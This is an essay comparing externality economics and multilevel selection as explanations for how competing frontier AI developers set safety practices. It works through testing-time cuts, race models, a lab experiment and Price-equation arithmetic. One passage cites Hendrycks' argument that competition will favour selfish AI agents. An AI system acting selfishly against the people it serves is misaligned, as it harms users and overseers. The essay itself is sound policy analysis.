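# Does multilevel selection add anything to externality economics in explaining AI developers' safety practices?

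## The two accounts of developer competition and the dispute between them

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, compete for customers, investors and staff. Within the limits set by law, they also decide how much work to put into safety, such as how long to test a model before release or how well to guard it against theft. Economists usually explain weak safety work in such an industry by externalities. The company pays for a precaution but most of the benefit goes to other people, so it spends too little on precautions. A smaller group of writers describes the same competition as natural selection at several levels at once, among the teams and habits inside each company and among the companies themselves. Biologists call this multilevel selection. Writers disagree about whether the evolutionary description adds anything to the economic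 one, and the answer bears on which safety practices can last and what governments could do about them.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests on its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the later model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and the newspaper's sources attributed the rush to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be growing more cautious. Eight unnamed people talking about one company cannot establish a trend, but the case is useful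 because both accounts apply to it.

An economist would start with the managers' decision. In an invented example, one more month of testing would cost the developer $10 million in sales and prevent $40 million of expected damage, $5 million of it to the developer and the rest to other people. The managers release the model without the extra month of testing because it would cost the developer more than it would save the developer. If they had tested, society as a whole would have been at least $30 million better off, and more if some of the lost sales had gone to a rival.

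The evolutionary account starts with the population of developers. If two developers are the same size, and one tests for six months while the other tests for one, the industry average is 3.5 months. Suppose the quicker developer reaches customers first and grows to three times the size of the other. The average weighted by size falls to 2.25 months, although neither developer has changed its schedule and no manager has weighed costs against benefits. Something similar can happen inside a developer when the team that ships on time gets next year's new hires and its shorter checklist becomes the default for other teams. The process can also raise the average again, for example if a badly tested model ruins the quicker developer.

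The OpenAI case appears to fit the economic account better, because managers anticipated competition and shortened the testing schedule. Supporting a selection explanation would require knowing which teams' habits prevailed inside the company, or how the shorter tests affected its growth in the following years.

### Terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person who chose it. If a fraudster uses a new model to empty a pensioner's account, the pensioner bears part of the cost of the developer's decision to release the model, although she had no say in it. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. If a developer creates and publishes a reliable test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the test is a public good because rivals can run it without having funded it.

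In a collective action problem, every member of a group would gain if all of them did something, yet each does better by not doing it. A common example is ice hockey, where players without helmets see and hear slightly better than players with them, so players leave their helmets off. When all of them do, nobody has an edge and everyone risks a head injury. The players already know the danger, so a locker-room sign about it would not help, as a discussion on the website Farnam Street points out, and they need a rule that binds them all.

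The result is a market failure, in which voluntary dealings leave people collectively worse off than some other arrangement would have. If every developer cuts a month of testing, for example, their models may come out in the same order and win the same market shares, but with more risk to the public. The externality account draws on these ideas to attribute weak safety effort to private incentives that leave out effects on others. Formal models of races between developers calculate the size of the shortfall.

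### Terms from evolutionary biology

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023) applies to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Individuals must vary, the variants must spread at different rates, and later individuals must resemble earlier ones. Biologists call the third condition inheritance, and Hendrycks calls it retention. None of the conditions refers to genes or motives, and retention does not require reproduction, so a testing schedule meets that condition if next year's schedule looks like this year's. Applied to developers, fitness is the rate at which a team, a practice or a whole organisation grows or finds imitators relative to others, and much of the dispute is about this comparison with others.

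Group selection goes back to Darwin. The philosopher Samir Okasha quotes him as arguing that, among early humans, a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but a tribe with many such men "would be victorious over most other tribes". Biologists largely rejected group selection in the 1960s and have since become more receptive, though they still disagree about what it is. *A Group Selection Perspective on Economic Behavior, Institutions and Organizations* (van den Bergh and Gowdy, 2009) lists six interpretations and adopts the differential survival and reproduction of groups within a population. Multilevel selection is the broader idea that selection acts at once among the members of a group and among groups, which in the case of AI safety are the developers.

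The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates the question of what selection acts on from the question of what ends up well designed, and attributes much of the dispute in biology to confusing the two. The same confusion could arise with AI developers. If developers that test thoroughly outgrew their rivals, that would be selection among developers, but it would not necessarily make the industry well organised for safety.

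Group fitness also has two senses. It can mean the average success of a group's members or the number of new groups the group produces. A developer that grows from 100 researchers to 600 does well if we count members, while one that stays at 100 but whose former employees found three new developers does well if we count groups. In *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, Bourrat (2023) argues that in the long run the two measures nearly always have to agree, because a group is made up of its members and its size limits how many new groups it can produce. He considers the difference one of perspective, while Okasha has insisted that it is factual. Bourrat accepts that the measures need not agree when a group consists only partly of the members under study, though he finds this unsurprising. AI developers seem to be such a case, because they consist of chips,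 contracts and capital as well as researchers.

### The levels, and who has applied selection to AI

| Level | What varies | What counts as success | How it carries over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practices and teams within a developer | Checklists, testing periods, readiness to delay a launch | More staff and budget; imitation by other teams | Written procedures, habit, the training of new hires |
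| Developers within the industry | Overall policy on testing and release | Revenue, capital, computing power, survival | Continuity of management, imitation by rivals, staff who leave and take habits along |
| Countries | Laws, public purchasing, willingness to slow development | A larger share of the world's AI industry; imitation abroad | Legislation and the officials who apply it |

The bottom row fits least well. Few countries host a frontier developer, and countries rarely disappear, so selection among them would have to work mainly through growth and imitation.

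Researchers have only recently begun to describe AI in terms of selection. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI agents and, in passing, that developers who care about safety compete with others who take shortcuts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his paper and so adds little independent support. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how the choices of developers, consumers and regulators determine which systems people use, copy or ban. All three works are mainly about which AI systems will spread, and they cover the practices of the organisations that build them only incidentally.

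Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, comes closer. He places employees within teams, teams within divisions, divisions within corporations, and firms within industrial and regulatory environments. He likens a firm's routines to genes, except that institutional knowledge also passes between organisations as well as down the generations. He also writes out the Price equation, an identity that splits evolutionary change into parts, for firms that use AI. But his subject is firms in general, so much of a multilevel theory of developers' safety practices has to be assembled from neighbouring fields.

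In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, because competition can exist where adaptation cannot. If every developer devised its safety practices afresh for each model, competition could be just as fierce and the externality just as large, but the practices would not evolve. A multilevel account therefore needs evidence that safety practices are inherited, not just evidence that developers are racing.

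### The relabelling claim

The relabelling claim is that multilevel selection restates the externality account in other words. The best argument for it is formal. Someone who knows what a safety practice costs, what benefits it produces and who receives them can describe the practice as having a private return below its social return. With the same information, they can also describe selection as acting against the practice within groups and for it between groups. The Price equation, which separates selection into these two levels, is an algebraic identity, so it cannot predict anything without added facts. The biologist Steven Frank remarks in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) that with a mathematical identity "there are always other ways of expressing the same thing".

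The evolutionary and economic accounts might turn out to be equivalent, and there is a precedent in biology. Researchers long treated multilevel selection as the rival of kin selection, which explains altruism by the genes that relatives share. David Sloan Wilson's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) quotes Jonathan Birch and Okasha, who reported in 2014 that most specialists had come to regard the two theories as equivalent because either gives the right figure for the change in gene frequencies.

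The use of Darwin's ideas in economics supports the same conclusion. The economist Robert Frank argues in *The Darwin Economy* that individual and group interests often diverge, and that competition then becomes an arms race whose gains cancel out. His main example is the bull elk, whose four-foot antlers help it against other bulls but hinder it when wolves chase it into the woods. Frank calls the gap between individual and group interests "Darwin's wedge", as Scientific American's *Evolutionary Economics and Darwin's Wedge* reports. He proposes taxing the harmful behaviour, which is a standard textbook remedy for externalities. Hendrycks also lists externalities among the problems that "survival of the fittest" causes in an economy.

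A sceptic can also argue that managers respond faster than selection does. Managers can change a testing schedule within a week, while selection among developers happens only as some of them grow and others shrink. On this view, when people foresee which practices selection would reward, they adopt them before selection has had time to act, so their incentives fully explain the change.

### The distinct-predictions claim

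Defenders of the distinct-predictions claim can accept all of the algebra. They hold that differential survival, inheritance and fission (the splitting of a developer, as when staff leave to found another) lead to outcomes that nobody could predict from incentives alone. The strongest version of the claim compares two industries with the same costs, benefits and laws. New employees and newly founded companies faithfully adopt existing safety practices in one industry, while staff turnover erases them within a year in the other. An externality model that contains only the payoffs predicts the same level of safety for both. If the levels diverge, the model has left out something that affects safety.

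Van den Bergh and Gowdy argue in general terms that mainstream economics usually treats a change of institutions as a deliberate choice among options, whereas an evolutionary theory tries to explain how the change comes about. They also describe a statistical effect in which a trait becomes rarer within every group but more common overall, because the groups where it is common grow faster. An analyst who looked only at the incentives within each group would wrongly predict that the trait would become rarer overall.

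A thought experiment in David Sloan Wilson's *The New Fable of the Bees* (2005) illustrates the role of relative success. Someone can raise everyone's chances of survival equally, including her own, without giving anything up. A self-interested person in an economics textbook would do it because she gains. Natural selection does not favour it because her chances relative to everyone else's stay the same. The AI equivalent would be a free software fix that makes all developers' models, including those of the developer who found it, slightly less prone to costly failures.

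In a 2015 interview with Robert Frank (Wilson and Frank, *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin. Here's Why*), Wilson made the general point that evolution depends on relative fitness, while formal economics is based on absolute utility. Frank agreed that the standard models ignore relative position, but said that an economist can add a concern for rank to an ordinary model with one extra complication, and that he had built such models himself. Wilson objected that formal models fail once a system becomes complex enough. Frank conceded this for systems with thousands of interacting variables, but not for the case at hand.

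Frank's reply seems right about the free fix. If the managers in the model care about rank, the disagreement over it disappears. But that amendment only concerns what people want. It doesn't address whether a practice outlives the people who introduced it or what happens to it when a developer splits, and the claim of distinct predictions has to be tested on those two questions. Similarly, the equivalence of kin and multilevel selection means that they agree on a total, but they can still lead a researcher to look for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two research traditions as complementary because they ask different questions, one about which trait would be optimal and the other about how traits change from one generation to the next.

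### What would count as adding something

Three tests make the dispute more definite. Multilevel selection passes the prediction test if, from the same facts about costs, benefits and laws, it predicts a different outcome from the externality account, and somebody could check which occurs. It passes the explanation test if it explains something the externality account takes as given, such as why developers with similar incentives test for different lengths of time. It passes the remedy test if it leads to a measure that an economist thinking about externalities would not have proposed, or shows that a familiar measure, such as a tax or a liability rule, would work differently than expected.

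The prediction test is the hardest to pass, and a theory that merely relabels a simpler one fails it by definition. The explanation test is easy to pass, because almost any richer theory explains something that a simpler one assumes. A new remedy deserves only as much trust as the prediction behind it.

Whether multilevel selection adds anything also depends on which kind of economics it is compared with. Static externality theory has a fixed set of actors with known payoffs, each of whom picks the best available option; nobody enters, goes bankrupt or splits in two. Multilevel selection could clearly add something to that theory. It is much harder to show that it adds to economics as a whole, which has evolutionary branches of its own. Friedrich Hayek argued that customs, morals and laws generally survive when they help the groups that carry them to survive and expand. *Evolution of Social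 Behavior* (Bergstrom 2002), published in a leading economics journal, presents models in which groups form and dissolve, and members reproduce according to their payoffs in a game played within the group. If the groups form at random and the game is a prisoners' dilemma with many players, where each does best by not contributing, selfish behaviour wins, but cooperation can survive if cooperators tend to end up together.

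A multilevel model of AI developers could therefore pass all three tests against static externality theory and still contain nothing unfamiliar to an evolutionary economist. But if "economics" covers every model an economist has ever written, no outsider can add to it, and the sceptic's relabelling claim is trivially true whatever AI developers do.

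## How externalities make AI developers underinvest in safety

Static externality theory can explain why developers underinvest in safety with three numbers. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer c = 10 (in millions of dollars, say) and brings the world benefits worth B = 100, mostly by preventing accidents. The developer receives a share β = 0.05 of those benefits, perhaps because it avoids an embarrassing recall. It would gain βB = 5 and pay 10, so it declines, even though the measure would have made the world better off by B − c = 90.

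A developer that considers only its profits adopts a safety measure when βB > c, but society gains whenever B > c. With these figures, the developer skips every measure costing between 5 and 100, even though society would gain from each of them.

The share β surely differs between risks. A chatbot that insults customers soon loses business for its seller, who therefore has a good reason to fix it. Companies have less reason to act when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Catastrophic risks are the extreme case. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of his scenarios, that justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if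 future generations are given no weight. A developer could hardly collect more than a small fraction of that benefit from its customers.

Where β is high, competition can even increase investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the costs when the model produces bad advice or abusive text. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't cover the full value of its safety work to others. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so his result doesn't apply to the harms for which β is smallest.

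### Charges, liability and binding agreements

The textbook remedy is a charge equal to what other people lose when the developer skips the measure, which is (1 − β)B = 95. Skipping it then costs the developer 95 on top of the 5 it forgoes, so spending 10 saves it 100. A charge of just over 5 would be enough to change this decision, since the shortfall is c − βB = 5. But a regulator who sets the charge at 95 doesn't need to know c, because the developer will adopt the measure if it costs less than 100 and skip it if it costs more, which is the best outcome for society. The regulator does need to know B, and estimating B for a catastrophe that has never happened is largely guesswork.

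Liability avoids part of that difficulty because a court can assess the harm after it happens. If victims always recovered their full losses, skipping the measure would raise the developer's expected damages by 95, which would have the same effect as the charge. If they recover only a fraction q, the developer's expected loss from skipping it is 5 + 95q. The developer would then take the measure in the example if q exceeds about 5 percent, but would take one costing 60 only if q exceeds about 58 percent.

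Bankruptcy weakens liability more than imperfect courts do. Suppose the 95 represents a one-in-a-thousand chance of 95,000 in harm, and the developer can pay at most 3,000 before becoming insolvent. Its expected damages are only 3. Adding its own benefit of 5 gives 8, which is below the cost of 10, so it declines again unless the law requires it to insure for more. A similar problem arises if a catastrophe would ruin every developer, whoever caused it. A developer that expects a rival to take the same gamble anyway has little to gain from holding back. Tan (2025) calls this the cancellation effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A penalty that falls only on the developer responsible would not cancel in this way.

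A binding agreement stops developers from skipping a safety measure without changing the measure's costs or benefits. Suppose the measure costs each of five identical developers 10, and each adoption gains every developer 5 because the public trusts the whole industry a little more. If all five adopt it, each gains 25 and pays 10. Each would still prefer to skip it while the others adopt, saving 10 and losing 5, but a contract that binds all five prevents this. However, the five developers together receive only 25 of the 100 in benefits that each adoption produces. They would turn down a measure costing 30 per adoption, although the world would gain 70 from it. An agreement among developers therefore addresses the harm they do to each other but leaves out most of the harm they do to everyone else.

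### Races between developers

The three numbers leave out the risk that safety work will delay a developer and let a rival take the market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this risk, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

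Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if this exceeds 1. With µ = e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

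Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that danger generally grows with the number of teams and with what they know about each other. Both conclusions have exceptions, as their formulas show when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Importance of capability (µ) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
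| Every team's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nothing | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% |

Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. When µ = 1, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. When µ = 5 and teams know only their own capability, a race among five teams is safer than a race between two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

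This model has no bystanders. A disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else, and teams with no information and no enmity choose complete safety. The danger comes from each team's wish to beat the others. Beating a rival is also an externality in the broad sense, since the rival bears the loss, but it differs from harm to the public.

Later models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety, so they don't give a regulator a settled answer on whether to let two developers merge. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that any developer can set off the catastrophe, so the most reckless one determines the risk for all. Anyone more careful loses ground without making the world safer. All developers therefore settle on the same level of caution, even if some care much less about winning. Polborn finds that two rivals are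 the worst case, because with more rivals a small increase in speed is less likely to decide the contest. On his formula, this holds only while the most reckless developer values winning less than avoiding the catastrophe. If that developer values winning more, three rivals are worse than two. In a different model, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

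### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the wish to win from the neglect of harm to others. In his model, N developers choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and Gan asks how large a cut in the danger would persuade a developer to accept another month of delay. If a common rule binds all of them, the cut only has to match the monthly discount rate, r = 0.25 percent. A developer racing on its own requires

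Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how far a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 percent, or 33 times as much. The first term is Nr because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The second term comes from the contest for the prize, and it accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

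In the main scenario, the racing developers face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. The chance would be 12 percent if the prize no longer depended on speed, and 33 percent if each developer still competed for the prize but counted all the danger from its own research. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap if we remove it first and 39 percent if we remove it second. Neither the contest nor the ignored danger produces a very fast race by itself, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed.

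These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the developers would put half their computing power into research, so the speed of the race is assumed. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent.

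Gan's model is more useful for comparing remedies. If only one developer adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the industry achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. Safety requirements without a speed limit also lose some of their effect, because developers race harder. When Gan raises every developer's safety work from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk falls only to about 54 percent. He therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Even his common rule maximises the developers' own payoffs, so it leaves out the public's losses, as does the contract among the five developers above.

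Developers might also restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, and in a disaster the firms lose only their future profits. The firms race if the danger is low, but keep pace with the threshold if the danger is high enough that racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. Self-interest can therefore protect the public, but only from dangers that threaten the firms badly enough.

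Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, but the two models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can only respond by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so a firm has a reason not to speed up if it knows its rival will notice.

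### A race model that already uses evolution

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model the race as a series of rounds. In each round two developers share a market worth 4. Working safely costs 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and goes 1.5 times as fast, and market shares follow speed. If nobody detects the unsafe work, a developer earns:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
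| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The first developer to finish also wins a large prize, and an unsafe developer runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose a safe developer that wins alone earns 1 per round from the prize, so two safe developers earn 0.5 each. If p is 60 percent, an unsafe developer earns 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 against a safe rival, and the rival gets nothing. Two unsafe developers earn 0.3 each. Each developer therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe.

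More generally, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is now the speed of unsafe work. For s = 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), a threshold of 78 percent for the same s. Han and his co-authors call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Below 33 percent they consider regulation harmful, because developers on average earn more by taking the risk.

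That advice depends on whose losses count. The paper also considers setbacks that spread to the other developers in the race, which leave the thresholds for short races unchanged, but it does not count losses to people outside the race. Suppose the developer bears only 5 percent of the harm from a setback, as in the example at the start, so that others lose 19 for every 1 it loses. Two unsafe developers then produce a total value of 1.5(1 − 20p), against 1 for two safe ones. Safety becomes better for society once p exceeds 1.7 percent, and the zone in which regulation does harm almost disappears.

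Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers, each of which is always safe, always unsafe, or safe at first and then copies its rival's last move. A developer compares its payoff with another's instead of calculating the best strategy, and is more likely to adopt the other's strategy if the other earns more. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

The externality account can therefore use evolutionary mathematics without becoming a theory of multilevel selection. The units in Han's model are whole developers, which contain no competing teams, never split, and copy each other's strategies intact. For most values of the risk p, imitation also leads to the same choice a manager would make by calculation. The exception is when the risk is between 67 and 78 percent, where all-safe and all-unsafe populations are both stable and imitation favours the unsafe one.

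### An experiment with the same payoffs

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested these payoffs on people recruited online. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units but then risked losing everything. The risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent for a winner who had made only unsafe moves. Under the 60 percent maximum, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

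Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would play more safely under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up, and play at 60 and 90 percent was practically identical. This is hard for a theory of incentives to explain, because the researchers' calculations favour starting unsafe at 60 percent and safe at 90. They added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and it did produce more unsafe play (one figure caption reverses the direction, but the test statistics and regressions agree). Participants apparently distinguished small risks from large ones but paid little attention to how large the risk was.

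The more striking findings came from unplanned analyses, in which the odds of an unsafe move roughly doubled after the rival had made one. In the preregistered regression, this effect is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The evidence on falling behind is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, participants who were behind were more likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but in a simpler regression the association is reversed. Each player's moves also depend on the whole history of the game, so these associations don't show that one move caused the next.

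A laboratory game can show whether people who face a model's payoffs behave as the model assumes, but not how strongly a developer would react. A developer decides through managers, boards and lawyers, over months, with billions of dollars and its reputation at stake. Those differences could make firms more or less sensitive to incentives than someone playing online for small sums. Everyone in this game was also racing, so there is no comparison with people who had no rival. And the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat risks to the public, where the externality account predicts the largest shortfall.

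### What incentives predict and what they take as given

If the externality account is right, a developer's safety practices follow its current incentives, regardless of its history or staff turnover. A charge of 95 should lead the developer to adopt the measure that costs 10, and repealing the charge should lead it to drop the measure, at least where there is only one equilibrium. A single well-documented practice that continued after its incentive ended, or disappeared while the incentive remained, would count against these predictions.

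The account explains less about where the developers and their practices come from. Gan begins with three identical developers and Fudenberg and Koh with two. Gan and Polborn vary the number of competitors, but neither explains how a new competitor arises or what habits it brings. Han's developers choose from three strategies that the modellers specified in advance. In the basic example, the managers can already choose the measure that costs 10, and nobody has to invent it, learn it from a previous employer or remember how to do it. The example also ends once the managers have decided, before the developer that saved 10 could outgrow one that spent it.

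## How a public goods game can be rewritten as multilevel selection

A model of selection has to specify how a decision about safety affects growth. Adding this to a public goods game makes it a model of selection within and between developers. The condition for a safety practice to spread then looks much like the condition for a manager to pay for it.

### A public goods game among teams

Suppose a developer has ten teams and some of them are careful, meaning that they record every failure they find in a model before passing it on. Keeping records takes up a careful team's time, but it spares the whole developer some recalls and emergency repairs, so careless teams benefit as well. Let z be 1 for a careful team and 0 for a careless one, and let Z be the share of careful teams in the developer. Each team's growth over a year is

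w = w₀ − cz + bZ.

Being careful reduces a team's growth by c. Each of the developer's ten teams gains b if all ten are careful, and proportionately less if only some are. Each careful team therefore adds b/10 to the growth of every team, including itself, and b to the ten teams' combined growth. The formula leaves out benefits to the public and to rival developers, though the latter would also help those rivals grow.

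In this example, w₀ = 10, b = 3 and c = 1. Only relative growth matters, so the scale is arbitrary. If 10 means a team keeps its size, 11.4 means it grows by 14 percent. Developers A and B start at the same size, with ten teams each. Eight of A's teams are careful, and two of B's are.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful share at the start | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
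| Growth of a careful team | 11.4 | 9.6 | 11.04 on average |
| Growth of a careless team | 12.4 | 10.6 | 10.96 on average |
| Average growth of all teams | 11.6 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Careful share after a year | 0.786 | 0.185 | 0.502 |

The share of careful teams falls within both developers, but their overall share rises from 0.500 to 0.502. Most careful teams are at A, which grows faster because it has so many of them, so the average careful team grows slightly faster than the average careless one. Van den Bergh and Gowdy described this effect in general terms. It is tiny here, even though the two developers differ a great deal.

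### The two-level Price equation

George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he turned to evolution, published his equation in 1970. For the careful share it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where a bar marks an average over all teams. The left side is the change in the careful share multiplied by average growth. The covariance is positive if careful teams grow faster than careless ones, and it measures selection. The last term measures transmission: it is the average difference between teams and their successors, weighted by growth. If every new team faithfully copies the practice of the team it grew out of, that term is zero.

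Substituting the growth formula into the covariance gives

Cov(w, z) = −c Var(z) + b Var(Z).

The second variance appears because Cov(Z, z) equals Var(Z): differences between teams in the same developer average out. The ratio Var(Z)/Var(z) is F, the between-group share of variance, so

w̄ Δz̄ = (bF − c) Var(z),

and care spreads when bF exceeds c. In the example, Var(z) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each developer's careful share lies 0.3 from the average, so Var(Z) is 0.09 and F is 0.36. That makes bF equal to 1.08, just above the cost of 1. The right side comes to 0.02, and dividing it by the average growth of 11 gives the rise of 0.0018.

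The same 0.02 splits into two levels. Let W be a developer's average growth, which is w₀ + (b − c)Z. Selection between developers is then

Cov(W, Z) = (b − c) Var(Z) = 0.18,

and selection within them is

−c[Var(z) − Var(Z)] = −0.16.

A's advantage over B narrowly outweighs the advantage of careless teams over their careful colleagues. Slightly imperfect copying would reverse the result. If 0.4 percent of careful teams gave up the practice each year, its overall share would fall.

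### Hamilton's rule

Biologists know the condition bF > c as Hamilton's rule. W. D. Hamilton proposed it in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, helping evolves if br > c, where c is what the helper loses in offspring, b is what the relative gains, and r is their relatedness: a half for full siblings, a quarter for half siblings and an eighth for first cousins. Biologists now usually treat r as a statistical measure of how much more alike two partners are than two random members of the population, and it can be negative (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). Shared ancestry is only one source of this likeness, so the rule can apply to teams.

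In the example, the average careful team works at a developer where 68 percent of teams are careful, and the average careless team works at one where 32 percent are. The difference, 0.36, is F. Careful teams therefore receive an average benefit of 3 × 0.68 = 2.04, while careless teams receive 3 × 0.32 = 0.96. The extra 1.08 just covers the cost of being careful. In this sense, F is the share of the benefit that returns to careful teams.

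The manager in the externality example paid for a measure if βB > c, where β was the share of the benefit that came back to her company. F takes the place of β in the selection condition, but it compares careful teams as a class with careless teams as a class, rather than measuring the return on anyone's decision. It affects which class multiplies even if no team knows about it.

### Three thresholds

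A team that cared only about its own growth would compare c with b/10, its share of the benefit it creates. At b = 3, keeping records would lower its growth by 1 and raise it by only 0.3, so it would stop. If every team stopped, each would grow at 10 instead of the 12 it would reach if all kept records.

| Criterion | Condition | Benefit needed if c = 1 | Met at b = 3? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
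| Self-interest of one team among ten | b/10 > c | More than 10 | No |
| Selection, with F = 0.36 | bF > c | More than about 2.8 | Yes |
| Welfare of all teams | b > c | More than 1 | Yes |

The welfare condition includes only the teams' costs and benefits. If careful work also protects the public, it could be worthwhile even when b is less than c.

How closely selection agrees with either of the other criteria depends on F. If each developer were either wholly careful or wholly careless, F would be 1 and selection would favour exactly the practices that raise the teams' combined growth. If chance alone assigned teams to a large number of developers, F would be about 1/10, and selection would favour exactly what self-interested teams would choose. Bergstrom reports the same result from a model by Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel, in which groups of N form at random and soon dissolve again. Cooperators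 take over if b/N exceeds c and disappear if it does not. (His article at one point prints the growth rates of cooperators and defectors the wrong way round, but the explanation that follows has them right.)

F can also fall below 1/10 if developers are more alike than chance would make them. Suppose there is only one developer, so that F is 0, and raise b to 20. As with the free software fix, self-interest and selection now favour different behaviour. A careful team gives up 1 and gets back 2, but its careless colleagues get the same 2 without giving up anything. Careless teams therefore grow faster, and the share of careful teams falls however large b is. Biologists have disagreed about what to call behaviour like the careful team's. Bergstrom recounts that David Sloan Wilson proposed "weak altruism" and Alan Grafen preferred "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful".

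### Why the rise is temporary

If A and B go on growing by the same rule and never split, re-form or acquire new rivals, the overall rise ends within a few years:

| Year | Careful share at A | Careful share at B | A's share of all teams | Overall careful share | bF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 50% | 0.500 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.185 | 53% | 0.502 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.724 | 0.132 | 63% | 0.507 | 0.98 |
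| 9 | 0.650 | 0.092 | 73% | 0.497 | 0.74 |

The overall share of careful teams peaks after five years and is back below half after nine. As A grows to make up most of the industry, less of the variation is between developers and more is among A's own teams, where careless teams have the advantage. Careful teams grow more slowly than careless ones within every developer in every year, so they eventually almost disappear.

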